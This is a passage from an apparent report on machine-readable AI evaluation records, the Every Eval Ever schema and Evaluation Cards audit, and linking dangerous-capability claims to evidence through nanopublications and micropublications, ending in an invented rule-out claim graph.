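# Machine-checkable reporting of AI evaluation results and the risk of selective reporting

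## How AI evaluation results reach their readers

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. A tester gives the model a set of tasks, scores its answers and publishes the result, usually as a number. Businesses consult these numbers when choosing a model, and developers rely on them when deciding whether a new model is safe to release. Regulators have started to use them too. Under the European Union's AI Act, for example, benchmark results help determine which general-purpose models carry systemic risk (Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, 2025, *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*).

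Testers publish most AI evaluation results in prose, tables and charts. Readers can rarely check whether a number is correct or supports the claim made from it. One proposed remedy is to publish results as structured files that software can read and test. Whether that would help depends on what goes into a result and how much of it readers can see.

### What goes into a score

*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) breaks existing evaluations down into their parts. The first is the system under test. Identifying it takes the model's name and version, whether it is the original or a fine-tuned variant (one with further training for some purpose), and whether the tester used a raw programming interface or the chat product. The settings are the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is, any tools such as plugins,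 and the budget of queries or of tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The model receives each task in a prompt template, which may add a few worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step. The answers are judged by an answer key, a human grader or a second AI model, though a grader model tends to favour answers from its own model family. A metric turns the judgements into a score, which readers can compare with a baseline such as the average score of human experts. The number of attempts also matters, since a model that may try ten times and keep its best answer will usually outscore the same model with a single try.

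A change in any of these can move the score considerably, as a case from 2023 shows. Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran a public ranking called the Open LLM Leaderboard. Users noticed that LLaMA 65B, a language model from Meta, scored much lower there than in Meta's own paper. The test was MMLU, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions covering 57 subjects. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* describes how the company's staff ran the same questions through three testing programs. HELM, from Stanford, gave LLaMA 65B 63.7 percent. The original code, by the Berkeley team that created MMLU, gave 63.6 percent. The software behind the leaderboard, from the non-profit laboratory EleutherAI, gave 48.8 percent.

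The prompts differed only slightly. One program left out the line that names the topic, and another put the word "Question" before each question. The programs differed more in how they determined the model's answer. A language model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The original code compared only the probabilities of the letters A to D and took the most likely letter as the model's answer. HELM used the whole vocabulary, so a model got no point if its most likely next token was some other word, even if it ranked the right letter above the other three. EleutherAI's program compared the probabilities of the complete answers, including both letter and text.

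No fixed correction converts one of these scores into another. LLaMA 65B lost about fifteen points under EleutherAI's method, while GPT-NeoX-20B, a weaker model, gained almost eight over its HELM score of 25.6, which was roughly the score expected from random guessing. The ranking also changed. Falcon-40B, a rival open model, trailed LLaMA 65B by 57.1 to 63.7 under HELM but led it by 52.7 to 48.8 under EleutherAI's method. These differences arose without any misreporting. EleutherAI's contributors later rewrote their code to match the original, but Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) still cite the episode in *Every Eval Ever* to argue for a common file format that keeps a score together with its settings.

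### Benchmarks, uplift studies and red teams

MMLU is a benchmark, which Eriksson and colleagues define as a combination of test data and metrics that a research community has adopted for comparing models. Once people have built a benchmark, software can run it without them, so developers can repeat it throughout a model's development.

A benchmark measures a model's output but does not directly measure what a person could accomplish with the model's help, which is what matters for many dangers. A human uplift study measures this by having people attempt a difficult task, such as completing a biological protocol, with and without AI assistance. The difference in their performance is the uplift. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) treats such studies as a form of field testing. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, includes only preliminary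 guidance on them because they raise difficulties that benchmarks do not.

In red-teaming, testers act as attackers and try to get harmful help from the model, adjusting their approach as they go. Expert red-teaming uses specialists, such as virologists, as the attackers. It finds things that fixed questions miss. But *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) observes that the exercise typically ends as soon as harmful content appears. It adds that red-team reports rarely include a comparison with what motivated people could do using ordinary web search, so nobody knows how much the model added.

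In industry, "evals" most often means benchmarks, according to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), while elsewhere the word also covers red-teaming and human studies. So a developer who announces that a model did well on its safety evals has not told the reader what kind of evidence there is.

### Where results appear

The fullest account of a new model is usually its model report, also called a system card or model card, which the developer publishes with the release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with tighter and looser safeguards, runs to more than two hundred pages. Other results appear on leaderboards, in research papers and on blogs. Batzner and colleagues counted 31 formats in the results they collected.

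Most of the evaluations in Anthropic's report are first-party, meaning the developer ran them itself. Some are third-party. For example, METR, an independent research organisation, tested the model's ability to speed up AI research. Governments also take part. In November 2025, Anthropic reported testing of Claude Opus 4.5 by the UK AI Security Institute and red-teaming with CAISI, the institute's American counterpart.

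Scores are also copied from one document to another. When Anthropic compares its model with those of competitors, it generally takes their scores from the competitors' own publications or from public leaderboards, and only sometimes reruns the test. A single table can therefore combine results from several procedures, which is how the confusion over LLaMA 65B began. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that scores from the company's earlier reports are generally not comparable with the new ones, because graders, datasets and policies change. Scores within a report can change too. OpenAI published the system card on September 3 and revised Astra's scores on HealthBench, a health-care benchmark, on September 22, after finding that it had misconfigured the test. The change log discloses the correction, but anyone who had already copied the old scores would have had to check the report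 again to see it.

### Dangerous capabilities, thresholds and elicitation

Some evaluations test whether a model could help cause severe harm. Developers tie them to capability thresholds, which are company policy definitions of abilities that call for stronger safeguards. Anthropic has two for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to produce or obtain such weapons and use them. It reaches CB-2 if it can stand in for the specialists whose scarcity now limits the development of novel chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets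 when given only a high-level goal.

A dangerous-capability claim is a statement that a model can or cannot do something dangerous. OpenAI's claim that Astra has reached Critical is positive. Anthropic's claim that Mythos 5.1 falls short of CB-2 is a rule-out claim. Rule-out claims are much harder to support. One well-documented success may be enough to show that a model can do something, but a failure might mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers gave it a poor prompt, too few tools or too little time.

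Evaluation results depend partly on elicitation, the effort to draw out a model's best performance. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, recommends that testers look for the score a model would reach with about as much enhancement as a motivated bad actor would undertake. It cites work by Glazunov and Brand, who raised performance on a cybersecurity benchmark by up to twenty times with measures that included letting the model use tools and reason in steps. But a model's performance can always be improved further, and the paper leaves open how much effort is enough.

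Anthropic's report contains no single score that a reader could look up and compare with the CB-2 threshold. Refusals depress scores, so for red-teaming, uplift trials and its automated CB-1 tests Anthropic often used an earlier "helpful-only" version of the model, without the training that makes it decline harmful requests. Even that version occasionally refused or underperformed. On two long virology tasks the model scored 0.81 and 0.87, above the 0.80 that Anthropic regards as notable. In a test of designing DNA fragments that evade synthesis companies' screening, it met every criterion for one of ten pathogens, though Anthropic doubts that the grading tracks real-world success. Biology experts gave the model a median uplift rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Two chemistry experts found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. Anthropic concluded, "with some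 uncertainty", that the model stays below CB-2, mainly because of weaknesses such as poor strategic judgement and a shortage of novel ideas.

Differences in software also still affect results. Anthropic recently updated its version of the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions with images, and the update reversed the ranking of two models. Claude Opus 5 fell from 0.59 to 0.55, while Claude Mythos 5 rose from 0.56 to 0.59. Anthropic does not consider the shifts meaningful for CB-1, which seems fair, since both models score well above the human expert average of 0.221 under either version.

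### Why readers cannot repeat the test

Outsiders can rarely rerun tests on the most capable models to check the reported results. The developers keep the weights private, and Anthropic limits direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted people and organisations. The helpful-only version is even harder to access. Outsiders who can use a model may still lack the data needed to score it. The original MMLU code uses token probabilities, which Hugging Face points out that companies do not always expose for closed models. The model may also have changed since the original test. OpenAI notes that its comparison figures for older models may come from later versions than the ones it tested at launch.

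Secret questions are another obstacle, but testers have good reasons to keep them secret. A published question can end up in the next model's training data, and that model may then answer from memory. Publishing a detailed task about acquiring a pathogen could also be dangerous.

Cost also makes some evaluations hard to repeat. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to achieve a high score on a single benchmark, ARC-AGI. Studies with people also need participants who are scarce. One Anthropic exercise paired five PhD-level biologists with specialists in language models and gave them 16 hours to devise a defence against an engineered crop disease. To repeat it, an outsider would have to find similar biologists and obtain the model.

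### From model cards to verifiable claims

In *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018) proposed that every released model should come with a record of one or two pages. They had in mind systems such as face recognition, where researchers had discovered only after the systems were in use that error rates were far higher for darker-skinned women. The card has nine sections, including the model's intended uses, the data and metrics of the evaluation, and results broken down by group. They filled in two example cards, one for a detector of smiling faces and one for a detector of toxic comments. Developers wrote the card themselves, and Mitchell and colleagues said that its section on model details should not force them to reveal proprietary training techniques.

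A year later, the question had become why anyone should believe what developers disclosed. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2020), who came from about thirty institutions including OpenAI, observed that more than eighty AI organisations had published ethical principles. These principles were not binding, and outsiders had little means of telling whether a company followed them. Brundage and colleagues argued that airline passengers rely on the laws, institutions and technologies around the industry rather than on aircraft makers' publicity about safety. They also argued that a developer that cannot tell whether its rivals are being careful has a reason to cut corners too.

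Brundage and colleagues wanted developers to make verifiable claims, meaning falsifiable statements whose likelihood people can assess using evidence and arguments. They made ten recommendations covering institutions, software and hardware. They proposed that a task force work out how to conduct and fund third-party audits, in which independent auditors get privileged access to confidential material so that the developer doesn't have to publish it. They also recommended that developers run red-team exercises and share more information about incidents, and that standards bodies develop requirements for audit trails, the logs from which an investigator can reconstruct how someone built and used a system. They wanted governments to pay for computing power so that academics can check industry's claims. They acknowledged that some important claims cannot be verified, that someone has to pay the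 auditors, and that being able to check a claim does not by itself give a developer an incentive to behave well.

It suggested that auditors could build on model cards, but none of its ten recommendations specifies a format for developers to publish evaluation results. Model reports have since grown from two pages to two hundred, but they are still written for people to read.

Developers could publish each result as an evaluation record, a structured file listing who ran the test, the model, the settings and the score. They could also publish each conclusion as a linked claim, a single statement with its own identifier and typed links to the records behind it. This would not help outsiders verify claims about dangerous capabilities if the facts that decide those claims, such as how hard the testers tried, stay out of reach whatever the format. Selective reporting is the publication of a subset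 of results that depends on how they came out, whatever the motive. The same structure would restrain it if missing results became conspicuous, but not if a developer could fill in every field for the favourable runs and leave out the rest. The orderly files might then even make the selection more credible than prose would have.

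## Machine-readable records of evaluation runs

An evaluation record stores each fact about a run in a named field, so software can collect thousands of records and sort them by model, tester or temperature, which is impractical with PDFs. A schema formally lists the fields that a record may or must contain, and a program can check any file against it.

Every Eval Ever is such a schema, together with a public database of records that follow it. The EvalEval Coalition, which spans many institutions, started the project in February 2026, according to the coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face*. Batzner and colleagues described it in full in June. The project collects existing results and runs no tests of its own. Many tests are run with a harness, the software that puts a model through a test. Harnesses such as HELM and EleutherAI's program each save results in a different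 format, and Every Eval Ever converts these into one, along with scores that people copy from papers and leaderboards.

About 150 researchers commented on the schema's design. A field was included only if at least one existing framework or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected that others could report it in future. These criteria keep the schema usable, but they also mean that facts few testers publish, such as how much effort went into elicitation, have no field of their own.

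### One record, field by field

In the invented record below, a testing firm called Northgate has put 250 questions about laboratory safety to Heron 2, a model from another company, Example Lab.

```json
{
  "schema_version": "0.2.2",
  "evaluation_id": "lab-safety-quiz/examplelab_heron-2/1780300800",
  "evaluation_timestamp": "2026-05-29T10:00:00Z",
  "retrieved_timestamp": "1780300800",
  "source_metadata": {
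    "source_type": "evaluation_run",
    "source_organization_name": "Northgate",
    "evaluator_relationship": "third_party"
  },
  "eval_library": { "name": "inspect_ai", "version": "unknown" },
  "model_info": {
    "name": "Heron 2",
    "id": "examplelab/heron-2",
    "inference_platform": "openrouter"
  },
  "evaluation_results": [
    {
      "evaluation_name": "Lab Safety Quiz",
      "source_data": {
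        "dataset_name": "Lab Safety Quiz",
        "source_type": "other"
      },
      "metric_config": {
        "metric_name": "Accuracy",
        "lower_is_better": false,
        "score_type": "continuous",
        "min_score": 0,
        "max_score": 1
      },
      "score_details": {
        "score": 0.62,
        "uncertainty": { "standard_error": { "value": 0.031 } }
      },
      "generation_config": {
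        "generation_args": { "temperature": 0 }
      }
    }
  ],
  "detailed_evaluation_results": {
    "format": "jsonl",
    "file_path": "3f8a1c52-7b0e-4d19-9a64-c2e85f10b7d3_samples.jsonl",
    "total_rows": 250
  }
}
```

The opening lines identify the file. They give the schema version that software should test it against, 0.2.2, and an `evaluation_id` that combines the names of the test and the model with a time. Northgate ran the test on 29 May. The `retrieved_timestamp` gives the record's creation date, 1 June, in seconds since the start of 1970. The two dates could be years apart for a score copied from an old paper.

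The `source_metadata` block records where the result came from. `evaluation_run` means the contributor has the output of an actual run, while the alternative, `documentation`, means someone took the score from a paper or a leaderboard. The value `third_party` applies because Northgate is independent of Example Lab. The other permitted values are first-party, collaborative and "other". Contributors choose the value themselves, and no software checks whether it is true.

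The `eval_library` field identifies the evaluation harness. LLaMA 65B's conflicting MMLU scores are all valid records, but their `eval_library` entries differ, so a reader comparing them can see that they came from different programs. The field is required, but the version number can be "unknown", as it is in Northgate's record.

In `model_info`, the model's identifier takes the form developer/name. The `inference_platform` is the service Northgate used to reach the model. A tester who runs a model on their own machines gives the name and version of the local software instead. Where a model runs matters because the same weights can produce different answers when different companies serve them.

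Each entry in `evaluation_results` is one score on one metric. The source type `other` marks a private or custom dataset, which means there is no public copy of the quiz. `metric_config` specifies how to interpret the score. A score of 0.31 is good on a toxicity test, where lower is better, but poor on a coding test. Even familiar metrics can be ambiguous. Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts a text, is 5.47 per token or 8.79 per word for the same predictions by Llama-2-7B. Northgate's metric is accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1. Heron 2 answered 155 of the 250 questions correctly, and the standard error of 0.031 means that another 250 questions of the same kind would typically move the score by about three percentage points.

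`generation_config` holds the settings. Northgate gave the temperature but not `max_tokens`, the limit on answer length, so a reader can't tell whether the software cut some answers short. A contributor who doesn't know a setting is supposed to omit it rather than enter a likely default.

The last block points to an optional companion file with the item-level data. Each of its 250 lines would contain a question, the reference answer, the model's output, how the harness extracted an answer from that output, and the score. A line can also record errors, including refusals. This is useful for dangerous-capability tests, where a refusal and a wrong answer may both score zero but mean different things. For an AI agent that uses tools, the line contains the whole transcript, including every tool call.

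### Converters, validation and corrections

Few people would retype old results by hand, so the project supplies converters, programs that turn existing files into records. The three main converters are for HELM, EleutherAI's harness and Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's framework for running evaluations. The HELM converter has to combine facts about a run from at least four files, as well as rename fields. Contributors have added converters for particular leaderboards, such as ARC-AGI.

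A converter can introduce its own errors. When the converter for EleutherAI's harness finds no numeric score for a question, it enters a score of zero and marks the answer as incorrect. Counting missing scores as failures would make a model seem a little worse than it is if the benchmark tests coding, and safer than it is if the benchmark tests dangerous capabilities.

Before a record enters the database, a program checks it against the schema, a step called schema validation. The program checks that all required fields are present, that each value has the right type, that fields with a fixed list of options use one of those options, and that there are no top-level fields outside the schema. It also warns of likely duplicates. Validation covers only the record's form, so the record would still pass if Northgate had typed 0.26 instead of 0.62.

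Nobody may alter a record once the maintainers accept it, because other people's analyses may already rely on it. To correct an error, a contributor submits a new record, and the old one stays with a `superseded_by` field that links to the replacement. The maintainers attach a retraction flag and a reason to any result that should never have been included. Someone who had copied OpenAI's first HealthBench scores for Astra from such a database could have followed the link to the corrected ones. But Batzner and colleagues describe this process as a proposal, since nobody had yet disputed a record when they wrote.

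When two sound runs give conflicting results, both stay in the database, because the maintainers do not decide which is right and every run gets its own random identifier. Anyone analysing the database therefore has to work out which records are duplicates.

An Inspect log gives the fullest account of a single run. It contains the task, the dataset, the software package versions, the settings, the steps the model went through and a trace for every question. The software writes the log automatically during the run, but a score that exists only in a paper has no log. Croissant is a format for describing datasets, and Croissant Tasks extends it to tasks for models, so it mainly defines tests. EvalCards, by Dhar, Sanchez Villegas and colleagues, is a template for the information that should accompany a published evaluation. It has no schema for the data of individual runs and is separate from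 the Evaluation Cards discussed below.

### The price of accepting partial records

Every Eval Ever requires little beyond the source, the harness, the model, the test and the score, and a record with no settings can pass validation. The requirements are loose because a schema that required a temperature, a prompt and a harness version for every result would exclude most of what the field has published.

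On 4 May 2026, the database held more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks, gathered from 31 formats. Batzner and colleagues estimate that rerunning all the evaluations would cost between $4,000 and $370,000, depending mostly on the price of the models, and they consider the low end unrealistic. They assume 1,000 short questions per run and leave out agents, repeated runs and human graders, all of which would add to the cost.

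Many of the records lack detail, though. About 71 percent of the runs came through alphaXiv, a website built around research preprints, and results from papers seldom include their settings. Every row has a model name, but the platform that served the model is missing or marked unknown in 98 percent of rows. If each of the 31 formats counts equally, so that bulk imports don't dominate, the platform is known in 27 percent of rows, and the temperature and token limit in 23 percent each.

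The database is good for finding out who has reported what, but much weaker for deciding whether two scores are comparable. I think accepting partial records was still the right choice for a historical collection, because a reader who can see that the temperature is missing is better off than one who has only a leaderboard. Accepting them for new results is harder to defend, since the tester knows the settings and could easily supply them.

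### What item-level files reveal

The rows with companion files allow much closer checks. Batzner and colleagues took HELM's published results for three older open models, Pythia-6.9B, Vicuna-7B and Falcon-7B, on 14 benchmarks, and reran the tests on their own machines. They converted both sets of results to Every Eval Ever records and matched them question by question using a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the text of the prompt and its reference answer, so two questions match only if their wording is identical. Then they counted how often the old and new scores agreed.

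Of the 42 pairings of a model with a benchmark, 39 could be compared. The other three involved Entity-Matching, a test in which the model decides whether two shop listings describe the same product. Both sides of each comparison had 1,000 questions with the same identification numbers but no questions in common. HELM draws its questions at random from a table, using a fixed seed so that everyone gets the same ones, but a newer version of a data-handling library had put the rows in a different order. Anyone who matched the questions by number would have compared answers to different questions without noticing.

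HELM published a score of zero for Pythia on a test of synthetic reasoning because every recorded answer was empty. Pythia had produced text, but each answer began with a line break, which HELM treated as the end of the answer. In the rerun, which used different software to serve the model, Pythia gave real answers and scored low but above zero. The item-level records showed the blank answers but not their cause, which Batzner and colleagues had to reconstruct from HELM's run files and source code.

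Some disagreement between old and new scores is due to chance. On WikiFact, a test of factual recall, the scores agreed about 92 percent of the time for all three models. The test uses a temperature of 1, so a model may answer the same question differently on each run. If it has probability *p* of getting a question right, two runs agree with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². For a hard question with *p* = 0.04, that gives 0.0016 + 0.9216, or about 92 percent. The comparison is rough because HELM had kept one answer per question and the rerun kept five, but it shows that chance alone could produce a disagreement of this size.

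A total score shows none of this. A published zero can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the software discarded its answers, and in the second case it cannot support a rule-out claim.

Item-level data also let researchers separate a test's difficulty from the ability of the models that took it. In item response theory, a method from educational testing, the probability that model *j* answers item *i* correctly is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_j − b_i)), where θ_j is the model's ability and b_i is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals an item's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Batzner and colleagues fitted this formula to three datasets, including GPQA Diamond (198 science questions, 69 models) and Wordle Arena (63 word puzzles, 46 models). The word puzzles were generally harder than the science questions and varied more in difficulty, which suggests that they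 will remain useful for distinguishing between strong models for longer.

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) make the general case for item-level data in *Science of AI Evaluation Requires Item-Level Benchmark Data*. Their collection, OpenEval, contains about 10 million responses to 155,000 items, or some 65 per item. The obvious objection is that a complete item-level record reveals secret questions, since Every Eval Ever's item-level schema requires the input that the model received. Evaluations with secret questions are therefore the least likely to come with an item-level companion file, though they are the ones for which outsiders most need the data.

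### How Evaluation Cards builds on the records

A folder of records does little to help an official decide whether to believe a score. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe a website, built on Every Eval Ever, that shows readers what is missing. To decide what a good report should contain, they reviewed 52 papers on evaluation practice and interviewed 12 people who run evaluations or use them in policy. The site combines three kinds of data: the run records, descriptions of benchmarks that a language model compiles from papers and dataset pages, and catalogues of models.

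Software can compare records from different sources only if their names for models, metrics and benchmarks match. One source may write "gpt-4" and another "OpenAI GPT-4", so software maps the variants to a single identifier. Reuel and colleagues checked 200 names of each kind by hand and found the mapping correct for 98.3 percent of models, 86.7 percent of metrics and 77.4 percent of benchmarks. The errors in benchmark names matter for the audit below.

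Each score then gets a path with five levels: the family of related benchmarks, the composite, the benchmark, the split and the metric. A composite is a named bundle of benchmarks, such as the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, and a split is a part of a benchmark, such as its algebra questions. "GPT-5's score on MATH" could refer to several numbers, but the path "MATH family > Artificial Analysis > MATH-500 > advanced mathematics > accuracy" identifies one of them. When a HELM record contains five benchmark scores and their mean, the software separates it into six results and labels the mean as a summary, so that no one later averages it with the other five.

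On top of the paths, the site computes four signals:

- Reproducibility depends on whether the temperature and the token limit are present. For agents, the record must also contain the harness, the plan of the run and its limits. One missing field is enough for a warning.
- Completeness is the average over 28 fields that describe a benchmark and its results, including its purpose, its scoring and its known limitations. Most fields count as 0 or 1, and a field with several parts can count as a fraction.
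- Provenance covers who reported the score, whether anyone else reported it too, and which risks the benchmark carries.
- Comparability raises a flag when scores for the same model, benchmark and metric differ by more than 5 percent of the metric's range, either between setups or between reporting parties.

The site's page for GPT-5 had 213 results on 118 benchmarks, and 202 of them lacked the temperature or the token limit. Only 27 of the 213 results came from OpenAI itself. Three organisations reported MATH-500 scores, which ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent. The site assigns no grades. The EvalEval Coalition writes, "Silence about a safety benchmark is itself information." This is true only if the reader can tell whether the developer did not report a result or the site did not collect it.

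### The audit and its limits

Reuel and colleagues used the four signals to audit public reporting as a whole. On 4 June 2026 their corpus contained 101,955 results for 5,816 models on 635 benchmarks, from 30 organisations. They counted the filled and empty fields in the records.

Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5 percent lacked at least one of the basic reproducibility fields. The token limit was absent from 95.6 percent and the temperature from 93.9 percent. This is strong evidence that the settings are not available in machine-readable form, but it is a crude measure of reproducibility. When a harness scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities of the answers, as in the LLaMA 65B case, the model writes no text and the temperature is irrelevant. Those scores differed because of the method of reading an answer, and a record could fill both basic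 fields without mentioning that method. The plan and limits were missing from every agent result. The schema may partly explain this, since these fields follow the layout of Inspect logs and results from leaderboards would rarely have them.

Median completeness was 10.7 percent, or three of 28 fields, which is about what any benchmark scores if the corpus has no compiled description of it. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a description, so the median fell among those without one. Benchmarks with descriptions scored high. On GPT-5's page, they averaged 93 percent, while the rest averaged 11. The median therefore mainly shows how few benchmarks the compiling software had covered, and a benchmark with a thorough paper could still score 11 percent. A few fields, including the link to a preregistration, were empty for every benchmark.

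Reuel and colleagues also found that 98.2 percent of the 49,865 model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. Mistakes in matching names can raise or lower this figure, and it excludes results that nobody contributed to the database. Well-known models and benchmarks more often have results from several parties. On MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, 41 percent of the models had results from two or more organisations.

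In 181 cases, several organisations reported the same metric for the same model, and in 94 of these their scores differed by more than the 5 percent threshold. Some of the gaps may exist because the organisations tested different versions of a model. Hugging Face reported 20.9 percent for Llama 3.2 on MMLU-Pro and Arcadia Impact reported 61.8 percent, but Meta released Llama 3.2 in several sizes, and the two may not have tested the same one. The number of diverging scores is also uncertain. For MMLU-Pro, the text of the paper mentions 6 models with diverging scores, while a screenshot of the site shows 82 out of 172.

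For 180 model-benchmark pairs, the corpus had both a first-party and a third-party report. The third-party records filled 16.6 percent of the basic reproducibility fields on average, and the first-party records filled 0.0 percent. Reuel and colleagues conclude that the reporting gap is more severe when developers report on their own models.

The data do not establish this. The audit measured records in a database, and Reuel and colleagues report no comparison with the developers' own documents. A developer may have published the temperature in its model report, and the person or program that copied the score may have left it out. This could plausibly happen with one converter that takes its data from LLM Stats, a service that compiles scores from many sources. Batzner and colleagues say the converter preserves the score, a link to the source, the relation between tester and developer, the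 price and the model's context window, but they do not mention the temperature or the token limit. If many first-party records were created this way, their settings would be blank whatever the developer had published. Third parties, meanwhile, can convert their own logs, which contain the settings automatically. The audit may therefore be comparing copied scores with converted logs as much as developers with third parties.

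An average of exactly zero over 180 pairs fits that explanation well, but it would also result if developers never stated their settings. Someone could find out by checking the developers' reports for those 180 pairs for the two numbers. Until then, we can safely conclude only that developers' settings were not reaching the database.

Developers could fix this for their own models by submitting records directly. The EvalEval Coalition encourages them to do so by marking results as verified when they arrive through an organisation's own Hugging Face account. The mark confirms who sent the record, but not that the score is correct.

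## Linking a capability claim to its evidence

An evaluation record might show that Heron 2, the invented model from the last section, scored 41 percent on a test. Before releasing the model, its developer, Example Lab, needs to answer questions such as whether Heron 2 would give novices serious help with a dangerous laboratory task. The claim that it gives no such help can be false even if every field in the record is correct, because reaching that claim from the record takes several inferences.

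To infer the claim from the score, a reader has to assume that the testers tried hard enough for 41 percent to reflect the model's ability rather than a poor prompt. The reader also has to assume that the questions cover the steps at which novices usually fail, and that 41 percent is too low to matter. Finally, the reader has to assume that a model that does badly on its own is of little use to a person working with it, and that the released model is no more capable than the one tested.

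*Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), from the Centre for the Governance of AI and the UK AI Safety Institute, breaks down a similar claim about cyberattacks. The developer starts with risk models, accounts of how someone could use the AI to cause harm. It derives proxy tasks from these models to stand in for the real attack, then chooses the test settings, runs the tests and connects the results to the claim. Developers already reason this way, but they leave much of the argument implicit. If they published each step as a linked claim, a critic could dispute one step without reconstructing the whole argument.

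### Nanopublications

Much of the work on linking claims comes from biomedicine, where researchers have more papers than they can read. The basic unit is a statement with a subject, a predicate and an object, such as "malaria / is transmitted by / mosquitoes". Subjects and predicates have identifiers, usually web addresses, and objects often do too, so a program can tell that two statements concern the same disease even if their sources use different names for it. The usual standard for such statements is RDF, the Resource Description Framework.

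A bare statement of this kind has no author and no evidence. A nanopublication adds them. The documentation for the software library nanopub describes three parts:

- The assertion is the main content, such as "Heron 2 stays below threshold T1".
- The provenance explains how someone arrived at the assertion, for example by which kind of study and with which parameters.
- The publication information covers the nanopublication itself, including who created it, when, and under what licence.

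Provenance and publication information are separate because the person who publishes a claim in this form may not have made it. If a university researcher turned a sentence from Example Lab's model report into a nanopublication, the provenance would point to Example Lab's report and the publication information would name the researcher.

A nanopublication can have an identifier computed from its content, called a Trusty URI. Changing even one character would produce a different identifier. If Example Lab quietly changed "below T1" to "far below T1", anyone who had linked to the original could see that the text no longer matched its identifier. A match shows only that the text is unchanged, so a false claim can still have a valid identifier. Proving that a test produced the stated score requires attestation.

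An author corrects a nanopublication by publishing a new version that links back to the old one, because editing the original would break its identifier. A reader who has only the old version must therefore search for newer ones that link to it. In Every Eval Ever, the outdated record links to its replacement instead.

More than 10 million nanopublications are publicly accessible, according to *Extending Nanopublications with Knowledge Provenance for Multi-Source Scientific Assertions* (Giachelle, Marchesin and colleagues, 2025). Nanodash has had a template for machine learning results, *Publishing the evaluation result of a Machine Learning experiment*, since April 2023. The user fills in a form with the algorithm (such as Random Forest), the task (such as spam detection), the dataset, the measure and the value. The form produces linked statements about one run, for example that it took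 a certain dataset as input and had an accuracy of 0.81. The template has no field for a threshold or for elicitation. It can express Heron 2's 41 percent, but not a conclusion drawn from it.

### Adding argument and counter-evidence

*Micropublications* (Clark, Ciccarese and Goble, 2013) objects that nanopublications record where a statement came from but not the evidence for it. That is enough for "mosquitoes transmit malaria", which nobody disputes today. But in the late nineteenth century, when the question was still open, the bare statement would have given scientists no reason to believe it. Most dangerous-capability claims are still unsettled in this way, so readers need the evidence as well as the claim.

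A micropublication contains a claim together with the statements, data and methods behind it. The smallest is a sentence and the name of whoever made it, since an author's reputation counts as weak support. Larger ones connect their elements with two kinds of link, "supports" and "challenges". Support passes along a chain, so if a method supports some data and the data support a claim, the method supports the claim. If someone challenges the method, software infers a challenge to the claim. A person who learns that a laboratory material was faulty could use these links to find the claims that depend on it.

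Clark and colleagues tried this on a 2010 paper by Spilman and others, which reported that the drug rapamycin slows or blocks a form of Alzheimer's disease in genetically engineered mice. The paper called the mice an established model of the disease and cited an earlier article. Clark and colleagues followed the link to the specific claim in that article and found that it concerned a different line of mice, and that the article barely mentioned the line Spilman's team had used. Few readers would have noticed the mismatch, because an ordinary citation points to a whole document.

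They also found a review reporting that such mice tend to have low body temperatures. The mice can become hypothermic in a water maze, a standard memory test that Spilman's team used, and hypothermia can cause amnesia. The reviewers had not directed this point at Spilman's paper, so Clark and colleagues showed how a third person could publish the challenge as a micropublication under their own name. An outside tester could challenge a developer's claim in the same way, without the developer's permission.

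Giachelle and colleagues later added a fourth part to the nanopublication, for supporting and conflicting evidence. Their claims link genes to cancers and come from software that combines sentences from many articles, whose findings often conflict. They published 197,511 claims in the extended form. The format can label a claim unreliable and give the reason, such as too little or contradictory evidence.

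### A rule-out claim as a graph

Suppose Example Lab claims that Heron 2 stays below a threshold in its safety policy. Northgate, the outside testing firm, ran the tests. The argument for the claim could have these nodes:

| Node | Content |
|---|---|
| C1: claim | Heron 2 stays below threshold T1. |
| T1: threshold | Novices with the model complete a restricted laboratory procedure at least 20 percentage points more often than novices with web search alone. |
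| S1: statement | Heron 2 knows less about the procedure than a specialist. |
| S2: statement | Heron 2 raises novices' success rate by less than 20 points. |
| R1: test result | Heron 2 scored 41 percent on a troubleshooting benchmark. |
| B1: human baseline | Specialists averaged 58 percent on the same questions. |
| R2: test result | In a trial, 9 of 60 novices succeeded with Heron 2, and 6 of 60 with web search. |
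| E1: elicitation | Northgate used a version without refusal training, gave it tools and spent two weeks improving the prompts. |
| J1: expert judgement | Three specialists consider the tests realistic and the elicitation sufficient. |

R1 and R2 would each link to a full evaluation record. The second group of links between the nodes is added after publication.

```text
C1  refers to   T1
S1  supports    C1
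S2  supports    C1
J1  supports    C1
R1  supports    S1
B1  supports    S1
E1  supports    S1
R2  supports    S2
E1  supports    S2

W1  challenges  R2
R3  replaces    R2
X1  challenges  J1
```

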